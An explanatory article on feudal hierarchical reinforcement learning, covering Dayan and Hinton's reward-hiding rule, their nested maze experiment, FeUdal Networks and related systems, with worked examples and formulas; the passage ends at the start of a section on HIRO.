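# Reward hiding in feudal reinforcement learning: workers that see only their manager's subgoals

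## What is a feudal agent, and what is hidden from its workers?

Feudal reinforcement learning is a way of building an artificial agent with several levels that learns by trial and error. A manager learns from the reward that the environment gives for the real task, and it sets subgoals for a worker below it. The worker chooses the agent's movements, and under the strict form of the design it earns reward only for reaching those subgoals. Dayan and Hinton modelled this arrangement on a fiefdom in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) and proposed hiding the task reward from the lower levels. Some later systems kept this rule and others loosened it. "Manager" and "worker" are metaphors for learned functions, now usually neural networks. A worker "obeys" when training has made it good at bringing about the states that the manager specifies.

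### Reward, value and the trouble with long tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

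Murphy's (2025) textbook-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, has an example small enough to work by hand. Five squares are arranged in a column. The agent starts on one of the three middle squares and can move up or down, and the episode ends when it enters either end square. The reward is 1 for entering the bottom square and 0 for every other move.

Most methods discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps counts as 0.86. The return is the discounted sum of all future rewards. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a certain policy. A Q-function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy.

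From the middle square of the column, with γ at 0.9 and the best moves from then on, moving down is worth 0.9 because the reward comes with the second move. Moving up is worth 0.729 because the agent must come back, so the reward comes with the fourth move. If γ were 1, both moves would be worth 1, and the Q-function would not rank the direct route higher.

The agent does not start out with these numbers. It has to estimate them, and the usual method is Q-learning, probably the most widely used algorithm of its kind according to Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of agents with several levels. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, and corrects it after every step:

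Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If all the estimates start at zero, none of them changes until the agent happens to step into the bottom square, and then only the estimate for that last move rises. The estimate for the move before it can rise on a later visit, and the one before that on a still later visit.

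This is quick in a column of five squares, but it may never start in a task of several hundred steps with a single reward at the end. An agent that moves mostly at random will hardly ever reach the reward, and every correction is zero until it does. This is the problem of exploration. When the agent does reach the reward, it must work out which of its hundreds of actions deserve the credit, which is the problem of credit assignment. Both problems motivated *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), which uses as its standard example Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with lethal traps and very few rewards.

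Tasks can also be hard when reward is frequent. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot on navigation tasks where the reward at every step is minus the robot's distance from a target. In one task, a robot that heads straight for the target pushes a movable block to where it bars the path. The robot has to walk away from the target first, which lowers its reward in the short run. A single policy made almost no progress on these tasks compared with a manager and a worker.

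### One cycle of manager and worker

A feudal agent divides the work by time scale. The worker acts at every step, while the manager chooses a subgoal only occasionally. The number of steps for which the worker keeps one subgoal is called the goal interval.

In this example, a cart is at mark 0 on a straight track, and the goal interval is five steps. A coin at mark 3 is worth a reward of 1 in the real task. One cycle runs as follows.

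1. The manager receives the state and sets a subgoal, say mark 4.
2. The worker receives the state and the subgoal, and chooses the cart's movements. The cart rolls to marks 1, 2, 3 and 4 and stays at mark 4 for the fifth step.
3. After each step the worker gets a reward equal to minus the remaining distance to mark 4. It collects −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0, which makes −6 in all.
4. The cart has picked up the coin on the way, and the coin's reward of 1 goes to the manager. The manager's record of the cycle holds the state at the start, the subgoal, the task reward collected in the meantime and the state at the end. Then it sets the next subgoal.

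HIRO, Nachum and colleagues' system, follows this pattern closely. The worker's reward is the negative of the distance between the state it reached and the state its manager specified, while the manager learns from the task reward summed over the interval. Other designs reward the worker differently, for example for moving in the specified direction or only for reaching the subgoal.

A feudal agent therefore uses two rewards. The task reward, which much of the literature calls extrinsic, comes from the environment and measures success at the real task. The subgoal reward, also called the intrinsic reward or pseudo-reward, measures only how well the worker did what its manager specified. If the coin at mark 3 were replaced with a pit that gives a reward of −1 but still lets the cart roll through, the manager's reward for the cycle would fall from 1 to −1. The worker's five rewards would stay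 the same, as they would if the track were empty.

Setting a subgoal is an action for the manager, and it can learn which subgoals earn reward by the same methods that a single policy uses to learn which movements do. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this explicit for teams in which one manager directs several workers. In its simplest example, a room holds three objects and the manager can send three messages. Each message gives a worker a reward that grows as the worker gets nearer to one of the objects. The reward has the same form for every message and differs only in its target. The worker can compute the reward from its own observations and the message, so the manager doesn't need to send the reward separately.

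The division helps both the worker and the manager. The worker gets feedback from its first step, long before the task reward becomes informative, and Nachum and colleagues count this among the main advantages of their design. The worker can learn to reach places before the manager has learned which ones are worth reaching. The manager faces a much shorter problem. In an episode of 500 steps with a goal interval of ten, it makes only 50 decisions, so credit for a reward has to be passed back through fewer steps.

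A hierarchy may rule out the best possible behaviour, which a single policy over basic actions can always represent, as Klissarov and colleagues point out. A division that fits the task badly can also slow learning. Murphy describes a drawback particular to feudal hierarchies, where each level optimises its own local objective, so the levels together may fall short of what one policy trained on the whole task could do. Some skills also fit the feudal format poorly. Murphy's example is driving in a circle, which does not consist of reaching any particular state.

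### Untrained, unseeing or uninformed

To say that a feudal worker is "blind to the task reward" can mean that its training does not use the task reward, that it does not observe the task reward, or that it receives no information about what its subgoal is for. A system can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Reward hiding is the training rule that a worker earns reward only for obeying its manager. HIRO follows this rule by updating its worker with the subgoal reward and no task reward. FeUdal Networks, the system of Vezhnevets and colleagues, breaks it by training the worker on the task reward plus α times the subgoal reward, where α (a different quantity from the α of Q-learning) sets how much obedience counts. Its manager learns from the task reward alone.

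A worker's observation is the input its network receives when it chooses an action. A designer can include the latest reward in an agent's input, along with the screen image. Vezhnevets and colleagues did this for every agent in their memory tests. One test used a T-shaped maze with an object at each end of the crossbar, one worth 1 and the other −1. The agent had to remember which was which over repeated runs, and for that it needed information about the latest reward. A designer could give a worker this input and still train it on subgoal reward alone.

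A worker may also observe everything it needs to work out the task reward without ever receiving that reward. In HIRO's navigation tasks, the task reward depends only on the positions of the robot and the target, and Nachum and colleagues list both among the things that "the agent" observes. They do not specify separately what the worker observes, although their general description gives the state to both levels. Under HIRO's training rule, no update rewards the worker for getting nearer to the target as such, but the worker may still be able to see the target.

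Purpose is the matter of information hiding, at least in its downward direction. In the scheme of Dayan and Hinton, which can have many levels, those lower down know the task they have received but not the larger task that it serves. A recent system for playing games with written instructions shows the same separation in another form. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (2021), the manager works from the language, and turns it into a sequence of targets. The worker gets the game environment and the current target, without the manual or the instruction that states the goal. It can observe the game well enough to move about in it, and still have no information about why this target should come before that one. (The manager in this system also departs from the simple cycle above, since it learns partly from the final result and partly from whether the worker reached the target.)

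These differences matter because reward shapes a worker only while it is learning. Afterwards, the worker still turns a state and a subgoal into an action, but reward no longer changes how it does so. Its response to a pit on the track then depends on whether the pit appears in its input and how it learned to respond to such inputs. If falling into the pit had stopped the cart during training, a worker that learned from subgoal reward alone would have had reason to avoid pits, because a stuck cart never reaches mark 4. If the pit had reduced task reward but let the cart pass, the same worker would have had no reason to avoid it, even if the pit was clearly visible in its input. A worker trained with a share of the task reward might have learned to stop short of the pit, or to go round it if the track allowed.

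Under strict reward hiding, a subgoal is linked to its purpose only because the manager has learned from the task reward that setting this subgoal tends to lead to reward. The manager will sometimes be wrong, most obviously early in training, when it has had little task reward to learn from. It may set a subgoal that is useless, harmful or beyond the worker's reach, or one that made sense when it was set but stops making sense two steps later, with the rest of the goal interval still to run. What does the worker do when the subgoal is a bad one?

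## Why did Dayan and Hinton hide the reward, and what happened in their maze?

The rule that Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993 deliberately gives a worker full reward for carrying out its subgoal, even if the subgoal is bad. In their hierarchy, each manager controls only the managers directly below it, and only the lowest managers can move the agent. A manager in the middle is also a worker to the level above. It can reward and punish its own workers in any way, but it is punished if it fails to satisfy its own manager. Dayan and Hinton modelled the hierarchy on a fiefdom because it is one extreme among the ways to organise control. They wrote that the rat's mind becomes "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who shaped animals' behaviour by controlling their rewards.

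### The two principles

The first principle, reward hiding, requires a manager to reward a worker for carrying out the manager's command, whether or not this helps the manager carry out the command it was given. Suppose a manager is told to get the agent out of a room, and it tells its worker to reach the east door. If the worker reaches that door and finds it locked, the manager has failed but must still reward the worker. The worker gets no reward if it misses the east door and happens to leave through the north one, even though the manager has then carried out its own command.

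Dayan and Hinton hid the reward so that the lower levels could learn before the higher ones. Many of the subgoals a manager sets at first are mistakes, but a worker rewarded for obedience can still practice on them. The lower levels can therefore become quite competent at their own subgoals before the agent has reached the highest goal even once.

Dayan and Hinton give less of an argument for withholding reward after a lucky escape through the north door. They think workers should just learn to obey and leave managers to work out what is best at the next level up. But withholding the reward has a clear benefit. If a worker told to take the east door got the same reward for taking the north one, the command "east door" would gradually stop predicting where the agent ends up, and the manager would learn little about the consequences of giving it.

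Hinton had been working towards this idea for some years. In the abstract of a 1986 talk, *Learning in Massively Parallel Nets*, he suggested that reinforcement learning might scale to large networks if some modules could set reward schedules for others, and he equated these schedules with the subgoals of conventional artificial intelligence. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a review first issued as a technical report in 1987, he argued that once a system has created a subgoal, it can learn how to achieve it, and the skill may be useful later even if creating the subgoal was a mistake on this occasion. A system can therefore assign credit for choosing a subgoal separately from credit for the actions that achieve it. Reward hiding does this by giving the two kinds of credit to different learners.

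The second principle, information hiding, works in both directions. A worker has no access to the orders its manager received, and the higher manager that gave those orders has no access to the choices the manager made to satisfy them. A manager needs information about the state of the world only at the level of detail at which it makes its own choices. It also needs a test of whether a worker has satisfied its command, and some measure of how efficiently the worker did so.

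Murphy defines reward hiding as the principle that only the top manager sees the environment's reward. Dayan and Hinton's 1993 wording is about what a manager rewards, and it also applies between two managers in the middle of the hierarchy, neither of which deals with the environment's reward directly. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, which Dayan co-wrote, departs from the strict version by letting workers experience immediate rewards or penalties of their own, besides the reward that their manager defines.

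### Five commands and a nested maze

Dayan and Hinton tried the scheme on a maze in which the agent must find a goal square whose position it does not know at first. The version they drew is 8 squares by 8, with a U-shaped barrier. They divided it into quarters, each quarter into four blocks, and each block into four squares. One manager is responsible for the whole maze, one for each quarter and one for each block. At each level, only the manager of the region that contains the agent is active, so a manager chooses only what to command, not which worker to command.

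Four of the five possible commands are moves north, south, east or west to the neighbouring region of the same size. The fifth, which Dayan and Hinton write as a star, tells the agent to search for the goal inside its current region. A hierarchy needs this command because its managers must at some point stop sending the agent elsewhere. A flat Q-learner, which is a single learner that picks every move itself, has no need for it. Searching is the only possible command for the maze as a whole, while single squares allow only the four moves because the agent cannot search inside a square.

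Each manager keeps Q-values for the commands it can give. These estimate path length, so lower values are better. They depend on the agent's location at the next finer level of detail and on the command the manager has received, so the same manager in the same place will choose differently under "go south" and "search here". Dayan and Hinton observe that a worker need not understand a command at first. After learning, the command's meaning to the worker is simply how it changes the worker's choices.

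Suppose the agent stands in the sixth row from the bottom, in one of the upper quarters, with no wall nearby. One round of commands might run as follows.

1. The top manager orders the quarter's manager to go south.
2. The quarter's manager compares its estimates of the path from the agent's present block to either of the two blocks just across the southern border. It orders the block's manager to go south.
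3. The block's manager moves the agent one square south, into the fifth row. The agent is still in the same block, so both orders stand.
4. The block's manager moves the agent south again, into the fourth row. This one step takes the agent into a new square, a new block and a new quarter, and satisfies the orders at every level.

Control returns to a manager only when the agent changes region at that manager's level, not at fixed intervals, so a command can stay in force for a long time. In their own copy of the paper, Dayan and Hinton add that the system needs a time-out for impossible commands, such as an order to search for the goal in a region that does not contain it.

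The designer decides in advance what the commands mean. In the simplified, two-level version that Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, the set of commands and the reward function for each are fixed before learning starts, and then both levels learn at once. Dayan and Hinton thought that managers might do without this advance knowledge. A manager could record the changes of state it has experienced and use the resulting states as subgoals, provided it rewarded them consistently. Later deep-learning systems such as HIRO do set states as subgoals.

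When a step moves the agent to a new region at a manager's level, the manager updates its estimates only if that change was the one ordered at all the levels below. Dayan and Hinton write that managers should learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". If a manager orders a move east and the agent instead goes south into a region closer to the goal, the manager does not count this in favour of going east.

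The rule also keeps a manager from undervaluing good commands that its workers cannot yet carry out. Carvalho, Melo and Santos (2023), in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies*, use this danger to illustrate non-stationarity, the difficulty that each level learns while the other level's behaviour is still changing. Early in training, a manager may issue a suitable goal that the worker fails to reach, so the good decision goes uncredited. A manager that learns only when its workers obey avoids this mistake, but it has to wait until they can obey. Dayan and Hinton found that learning ran entirely from the bottom up at first. Later the highest levels found appropriate commands, and learning ran from the top down as well. This helped because the highest levels use a coarse map with far fewer states, which makes the best command easier to work out.

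### Finding the goal, and finding it again

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with flat Q-learning in a similar maze of 32 by 32 squares. They plotted the number of steps the agent needed to reach the goal, averaged over all test locations, against the number of learning iterations, up to 500.

The feudal system at first learned more slowly than the flat system. Many of its low-level actions did not achieve what the higher levels had ordered, and the managers had to learn not to give impossible commands or order searches in the wrong places. After a while it learned much faster than the flat system. Robertson's (2005) honours thesis, *Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Balance Conflicting Sub-Problems*, which adapted the method to another task, describes the flat learner as ahead for only the first few iterations and far behind after about 500.

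Dayan and Hinton attribute the feudal system's later speed to better exploration. A flat learner looking for the goal tries one square after another. Once the top manager has estimates that favour a distant quarter of the maze, it can send the agent there with a few large-scale commands, so the agent need not explore everything on the way. Tests on mazes of several sizes suggested that the feudal system overtakes the flat one after fewer iterations as the task becomes more complex.

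On the 8 by 8 maze, the commands the system learned were generally correct except on the right-hand side of the barrier. At one square the agent went north when south would have been better, an error Dayan and Hinton attribute to how they had divided up the space.

Then they moved the goal. Learning again started slowly and sped up later. The slow part this time was learning not to search in the original place. After that, the system could explore efficiently because its low-level Q-values still held implicit knowledge of how to get around the maze.

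A flat learner's Q-values all measure the distance to one goal, so moving the goal makes nearly all of them wrong. In the feudal system, the Q-values for "go north" or "go east" concern the way to a neighbouring region, so they stay correct as long as the walls don't move. Only the estimates for "search here" go out of date. The top manager, whose orders are always to search, keeps sending the agent to the quarter that used to contain the goal. When that quarter's manager is ordered to search, it sends the agent to the old block, and the block's manager sends it to the old square. Elsewhere, managers that have learned not to order a search of the region where the goal now lies have to unlearn this.

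Most of what the workers knew was therefore still useful, but it did not help the agent notice the change. A worker told to move towards the old quarter did so as competently as before and earned its reward. Reward hiding gave it no reason to do anything else. The managers had to change their commands, and until they did, the workers took the agent efficiently to the wrong place. Dayan and Hinton did not measure the two parts separately, so this account rests on their explanation and on how the estimates work. The test also covers only managers that keep giving outdated commands after the task changes. It does not show what happens when a sensible command becomes outdated while a worker is still carrying it out.

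The graph is better evidence for the shape of the learning curves than for the size of the feudal system's advantage. Dayan and Hinton say they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters and warn readers to interpret the results with care. Better tuning of either the flat learner or the feudal system might have changed the gap between them. Dayan and Hinton also do not report how many separate training runs each curve is based on.

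### The costs they accepted

The scheme needs a sensible division of the task. Dividing a maze into quarters works because squares that are close together end up in the same region. Dayan and Hinton expected poor performance if the regions at high levels did not cover contiguous areas at the lower ones. Many tasks also have no obvious map to divide in this way.

Even with a good division, each worker has to learn to satisfy every subgoal that its manager sets, appropriate or not. By a rough count, a flat learner on the 32 by 32 maze needs 4,096 estimates, one for each of four moves on 1,024 squares. The lowest level of the feudal system needs five times as many, 20,480, because it keeps separate estimates for each of the five commands, and the levels above add more. Much of what the workers learn is irrelevant to the current goal. Dayan and Hinton concede that the method can be very inefficient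 for some tasks, and they recommend it mainly for environments in which the tasks can change. The task in the maze changed when the goal moved, and skills that had been irrelevant to the first goal could then help with the second.

Robertson ran into this problem in a harder setting, where a simulated creature in a 6 by 6 world had to keep itself fed, watered and healthy. Seven variables described the creature's situation. Robertson split each in two, which gave 128 coarse states, and made reaching each state a possible command in all the others. Many of these commands were impossible to carry out, and the system spent much of its time attempting them. It did far worse than a flat learner. This suggests that the maze result depended heavily on having only five commands with obvious meanings, but the comparison is not a clean test of the 1993 design because Robertson also had to invent an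 untried learning rule for the top manager.

Another drawback comes from information hiding. A worker that knew the purpose of its command could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. Suppose a quarter's manager is told to go south and sends the agent east, towards a known gap in a wall. The block's manager may be next to a closer gap, but it can't know that the aim is to get south, and under reward hiding it would earn nothing for using that gap.

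Dayan and Hinton accepted this loss because the alternative would make each worker's problem much larger. Each manager at the lowest level of the large maze has four squares, five commands and four moves to consider, which requires 80 estimates. If it also had to take account of the command one level further up, the number could rise to 400, and every further level could multiply it again. Eventually every worker would have a state space as large as the whole problem, which would defeat the purpose of the hierarchy. This argument applies most directly to systems that, like theirs, keep a separate estimate for every combination of state and command. It also does not show that a worker must never learn from the task reward. Dayan and Hinton describe two systems that Jameson had built independently in 1992 to balance a pole. In one, the lower level learned only to follow the upper level's commands.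 In the other, both levels received the same reward from the world. Both systems kept the pole up for long periods.

Dayan and Hinton worried more that a manager's view might be too coarse for its task. If a wall runs through the middle of a quarter, whether the agent can leave to the east depends on which side of the wall it is on, but the top manager sees only that it is somewhere in the quarter. The same command in what looks like the same state will therefore sometimes work and sometimes fail. They warn that this can make the task insoluble, and they propose adding a method that detects such cases and switches to a finer division. Kaelbling and colleagues describe one algorithm of this type, Moore's PartiGame, which splits a cell of its map when the cell proves too coarse to get the agent past an obstacle. The version they describe works only where actions have predictable results.

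The 1993 paper does not prove that its algorithm converges. Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, objected that the algorithm was tailored to a specific kind of problem and did not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. His own method also gives each subtask a local reward, and he proved that it converges to a policy that solves each subtask as well as possible given how the subtasks below it behave. Proofs for feudal designs came much later. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *An ODE method approach for proving convergence and stability of Q-learning*, present a theorem on the convergence and stability of their own feudal Q-learning scheme. Carvalho and colleagues proved that in a two-level hierarchy, a manager using Q-learning converges if its worker's policy converges and the manager keeps trying every goal in every state.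 However, their manager observes the full state, as a flat learner would, so the proof does not cover the coarse view that worried Dayan and Hinton.

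## Do FeUdal Networks hide the task reward from the worker?

No. When Vezhnevets and colleagues built FeUdal Networks at DeepMind in 2017, they took what they call "a softer approach" than Dayan and Hinton's complete concealment of the task reward. Their worker learns to maximise

R(t) + α Rᴵ(t)

Here R(t) is the return in task reward from step t, Rᴵ(t) is the return in subgoal reward, and α is the weight on Rᴵ(t). The experiments used values of α between 0 and 1. At 0 the subgoal reward has no effect, and at 1 the two returns count equally, so no value in this range removes the task reward.

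Later accounts sometimes leave out the worker's task reward. Klissarov and colleagues, for example, give the subgoal term as the worker's whole reward, which would make FeUdal Networks a strict feudal system.

In the memory tests, the worker could also observe the latest reward. But the manager only ever passes it a list of numbers that specifies a direction, with no information about what lies that way or why moving that way might lead to reward.

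### Directions on a learned map

The cart's subgoal in the earlier example was a mark on the track. In a video game the input is a screen image, with no ready-made list of positions to choose from, so the manager has to learn its own description of the situation. Both levels share several layers of a neural network that turn the image into features. A further layer, which belongs to the manager, turns those features into s(t), a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. (This learned map is a weak point in some settings: Nachum and colleagues re-created most of the design for their simulated robot, and it learned almost nothing.)

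The manager feeds s(t) into a network with memory, which outputs the subgoal g(t), a list with as many numbers as s(t). The system then scales g(t) to length 1, so it gives a direction but no distance. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can more reliably shift the state one way than reach an arbitrary point. One direction can also be useful in many places, and their examples are evading an enemy and swimming up for air.

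The subgoal reward measures how well the agent's movement on the map matches the direction set. It uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The worker's reward at step t is an average over recent subgoals:

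rᴵ(t) = (1/c) Σ cos( s(t) − s(t − i), g(t − i) ), with i running from 1 to c

In this formula, g(t − i) is the subgoal that the manager set i steps ago, and s(t) − s(t − i) is the agent's movement since then. The horizon c is the number of steps over which a subgoal is meant to take effect. It was ten in the experiments.

Suppose a map has two dimensions, the horizon is two steps, and the manager has set the subgoal (1, 0), or "east", at each of the last two steps. The agent has moved from (0, 0) to (0, 4) and then to (3, 4). Since the latest subgoal it has moved by (3, 0), which is exactly east, so the cosine between its movement and the subgoal is 1. Since the subgoal before that it has moved by (3, 4), a distance of 5, so the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. The worker's reward is the average, 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every movement had been ten times shorter. Because the subgoal is a direction,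 the worker can't complete it by reaching any point on the map.

### How each level learns

A designer could train the whole network as one piece, by calculating how a small change in each of its weights would alter the worker's success. These calculated changes are called gradients. Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected this option because the manager's output would then lose its meaning as a direction and become just another internal signal. In their system no gradients pass between the manager and the worker. The manager learns by its own rule:

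∇g(t) = A(t) ∇θ cos( s(t + c) − s(t), g(t) )

The left-hand side is shorthand for the update to the subgoal. θ stands for the manager's adjustable weights, and ∇θ for the change in those weights that would raise the cosine fastest. The difference s(t + c) − s(t) is the actual movement over the c steps after the manager set the subgoal. The advantage A(t) is R(t) − V(t), where V(t) is the manager's estimate of the return, so it is positive when the task went better than expected.

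Suppose the manager set the subgoal (1, 0), due east, and the agent moved by (3, 4). If the return was better than expected, the update turns the subgoal for that situation from due east towards (0.6, 0.8), the direction the agent went. If the return was worse than expected, the update turns the subgoal away from that direction. This manager therefore learns even from movements it did not order, whereas Dayan and Hinton's managers learned only when their workers had carried out the order.

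The update treats positions on the map as fixed. Otherwise the manager could raise the cosine by changing the map so that any movement lined up with its subgoal, without choosing better subgoals.

The rule also depends on an assumption about the worker. Vezhnevets and colleagues derive the rule by treating the manager's choice and the worker's response as one long action that takes the agent to a new state c steps later. The derivation is exact if the directions of the resulting movements follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on the subgoal's direction, in which directions further from the subgoal's are less likely. The subgoal reward trains the worker to make this roughly true. The task reward can make it less true, because the worker sometimes receives it for moving in a direction the manager did not set.

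### Why the worker cannot ignore its subgoals

The manager sets a new direction at every step, not once per goal interval. Its slower time scale comes from the ten-step horizon and from its memory network, a dilated LSTM with cells divided into ten groups. Only one group updates at each step, so each group can hold information for longer.

To stop the worker's instructions from jumping about, the system adds up roughly the last ten subgoals and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix φ. The result, w(t), is a list of 16 numbers:

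w(t) = φ( g(t − c) + … + g(t) )

The worker's own network reads the screen features and produces a matrix U(t), with a row of 16 numbers for each possible action. Multiplying a row by w(t) gives that action a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into π(t), the probabilities with which the worker picks its actions:

π(t) = softmax( U(t) w(t) )

The matrix φ has no bias, so the system adds no constant after the multiplication. With a constant, the worker could learn to set the rest of φ to zero and act on the constant alone, whatever the manager did.

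For example, if the vectors had two numbers instead of 16, the row for "left" could be (1, 0) and the row for "right" could be (−1, 0). If w(t) is (1, 0), the scores are 1 and −1, and the worker goes left with 88% probability. If w(t) is (−1, 0), it goes right with the same probability. If w(t) is zero, the two actions are equally likely.

Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the manager's output always influences the final policy, but this doesn't guarantee that the worker obeys. In the small example, the worker goes left 88% of the time under both (1, 2) and (1, −2), because only the first number affects its scores. If every subgoal the manager sets in some situation shares a component like this, the worker can learn a preference there that none of them overturns. The preferences it learns depend on its rewards, which include the task reward.

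### What the task reward adds

Suppose a coin worth 1 lies one step away, directly opposite to the subgoal, and the horizon is a single step. A step that follows the subgoal exactly earns the worker α. A step to the coin earns 1 − α, because the worker collects the coin but loses α for moving the wrong way. The coin is the better choice if α is below 0.5. Under strict reward hiding, the worker would get 1 for following the subgoal and −1 for stepping to the coin, so it would always leave the coin. The full system also counts later rewards and averages over ten subgoals, so 0.5 is not its real threshold, but the worker faces the same kind of trade-off.

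In many of the experiments, the worker also discounts future rewards more heavily than the manager does. In most of the Atari games, the worker's discount factor was 0.95, so a task reward 50 steps away counted for about 8% of its value. With a manager's discount factor of 0.99, the same reward counted for about 61%. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that this lets the worker focus on immediate rewards while the manager focuses on long-term ones. The worker is still rewarded directly for collecting a coin beside its path, but distant rewards influence it mainly through the manager's subgoals.

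The most direct evidence on reward hiding is a test of a purely feudal version, whose worker learned from the subgoal reward alone. It did worse than the full system, and Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the worker benefits from experiencing the external reward. But it did better than three other altered versions:

- In a "non-feudal" version, the worker earned no subgoal reward, and gradients from the worker trained the manager's output.
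- In another, the manager learned to pick subgoals by a standard method for choosing continuous actions, without the special update rule.
- In the last, subgoals were absolute positions on the map instead of directions.

So hiding the task reward hurt performance less than removing any of these other parts of the design. The non-feudal result also suggests that task reward is a poor substitute for meaningful subgoals, although that version changed how both levels learn, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the worker's reward. The test of the purely feudal version does not show why the task reward helped. It may have made the last few movements before a reward more precise, made up for bad subgoals early in training, or improved the screen features that both levels share.

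The best value of α, the weight on the worker's reward for following the manager's goals, depended on the game. Vezhnevets and colleagues held the other learning settings fixed, varied α from 0 to 1 and compared scores after 200 million observations. In Gravitar and Amidar, higher α clearly went with higher scores. In other games the best value could be below 1.

A related system did much worse when its worker received no task reward. In *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017) built an agent whose manager picks a part of the screen, or a feature the network has learned to detect, and rewards the worker for changing it. The worker's reward is β times the task reward plus (1 − β) times the subgoal reward, so β = 0 is strict reward hiding. Of the five values of β they tried in four Atari games, 0.75 was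 the best in every game, and agents with β = 0 did very poorly.

The difference is probably due in large part to the subgoals. This manager chose from only 32 features or 37 screen options, and kept each choice for 100 steps. Dilokthanakul and colleagues explain that a worker limited to so few subgoals cannot produce the fine-grained behaviour that a game demands. The manager in FeUdal Networks can specify any direction on its map and adjust it at every step, so even a worker that only follows its subgoals can do more.

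Dilokthanakul and colleagues also show an agent in Montezuma's Revenge moving to a patch of the screen over a ladder, as its manager specified. The manager then selects a different patch, but the worker ignores the change and collects the key, which earns task reward. They present this as an advantage because the manager does not completely control the worker. It also means that a good score may not be due to the manager. In an update later that year, they reported that an agent with no hierarchy did as well in this game when it learned from the same mixture of rewards, and that the manager's decisions did not seem to contribute much.

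FeUdal Networks faces a similar doubt. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that giving task reward to the low level calls the benefit of the high level into question. The poor results of the non-feudal version are some evidence that the manager matters, since it had the same network architecture. Vezhnevets and colleagues also gave the manager's dilated memory to an agent without a hierarchy, and it generally did worse than both FeUdal Networks and their ordinary baseline. But they did not report a test like the one in the 2017 update, with a flat agent that learns from both kinds of reward.

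### Montezuma's Revenge in 2017

The system's best-known result came from Montezuma's Revenge, where Vezhnevets and colleagues compared it with a flat agent that had a standard memory network and about as many parameters. They had to widen their search for good settings before the flat agent made any progress. It then needed more than 300 million observations to reach 400 points, the score for taking the key and opening a door in the first room, and it stayed there until about 900 million. FeUdal Networks solved the first room in under 200 million observations, went on to several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points.

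For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average of the five agents with the best final scores, so these curves show what well-tuned agents could do. FeUdal Networks led by a factor of seven in Frostbite, but the flat agent did better in Alien, Seaquest and Breakout.

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent earns its first task reward by picking up the key. Until then, the worker's task reward is zero, so the softer rule trains the worker just as strict reward hiding would. To see what subgoals the manager had learned to set, Vezhnevets and colleagues found the later state on the agent's path that best matched the direction of each step's subgoal. The most frequent matches included the ladder and the key, roughly the same places that other researchers had earlier specified by hand.

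The score is now of historical interest. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports the best results so far on ten especially hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, with some of the largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge. (FeUdal Networks used 32 parallel streams, so it belongs to a different class.) The paper's agent, Wayfarer, uses the task reward differently from FeUdal Networks. Its skills learn only from changes in a learned representation of the environment, not from the task reward. A separate network learns from the task reward and can choose either a skill or a single action, so the agent can still take a rewarding action directly.

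### Holding one subgoal fixed

Vezhnevets and colleagues also looked at what the worker does when its subgoal stays fixed. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, they recorded the manager's subgoals during play, picked one at random, and fed it to the worker as a constant input for a whole episode. They then averaged the images of the submarine to map where it had spent its time.

The worker kept behaving in ways that matched the subgoal. With some subgoals the submarine stayed in a particular part of the screen, and with one it surfaced for air. A similar test in a water maze, a circular pool with a hidden platform, used random subgoals and held each one for 200 steps. Different subgoals sent the agent along different paths from the same starting point.

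This is good evidence that a subgoal has a fairly stable meaning for the worker. The worker continued the behaviour without moment-to-moment correction from the manager, long after the ten steps for which the manager had chosen the subgoal. The subgoal was a direction, which has no end point, so the worker had no built-in reason to stop.

The architecture accounts for some of this persistence. When the subgoal is constant, so is w(t) after the first few steps, and only the worker's processing of the screen can change its choices. The test therefore shows how a trained worker responds to an unusual input, but not what it would learn if its manager kept giving it a useless subgoal during training, when reward could still change its behaviour.

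The test also cannot show how a worker would behave if it had never learned from the task reward. This worker had learned from both rewards, and either could have shaped what it did under a fixed subgoal. Surfacing for air, for example, is useful in Seaquest whatever subgoal the manager sets. The maps also do not show how often, if ever, the submarine left its usual area when a task reward came within reach. A direct test would give the same fixed subgoal to a purely feudal worker and to one trained on both rewards, place a task reward off the path, and count how often each went to get it. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained both kinds of worker but report the fixed-subgoal test only for the full system.

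## How does HIRO train a worker that sees only its distance from a goal?

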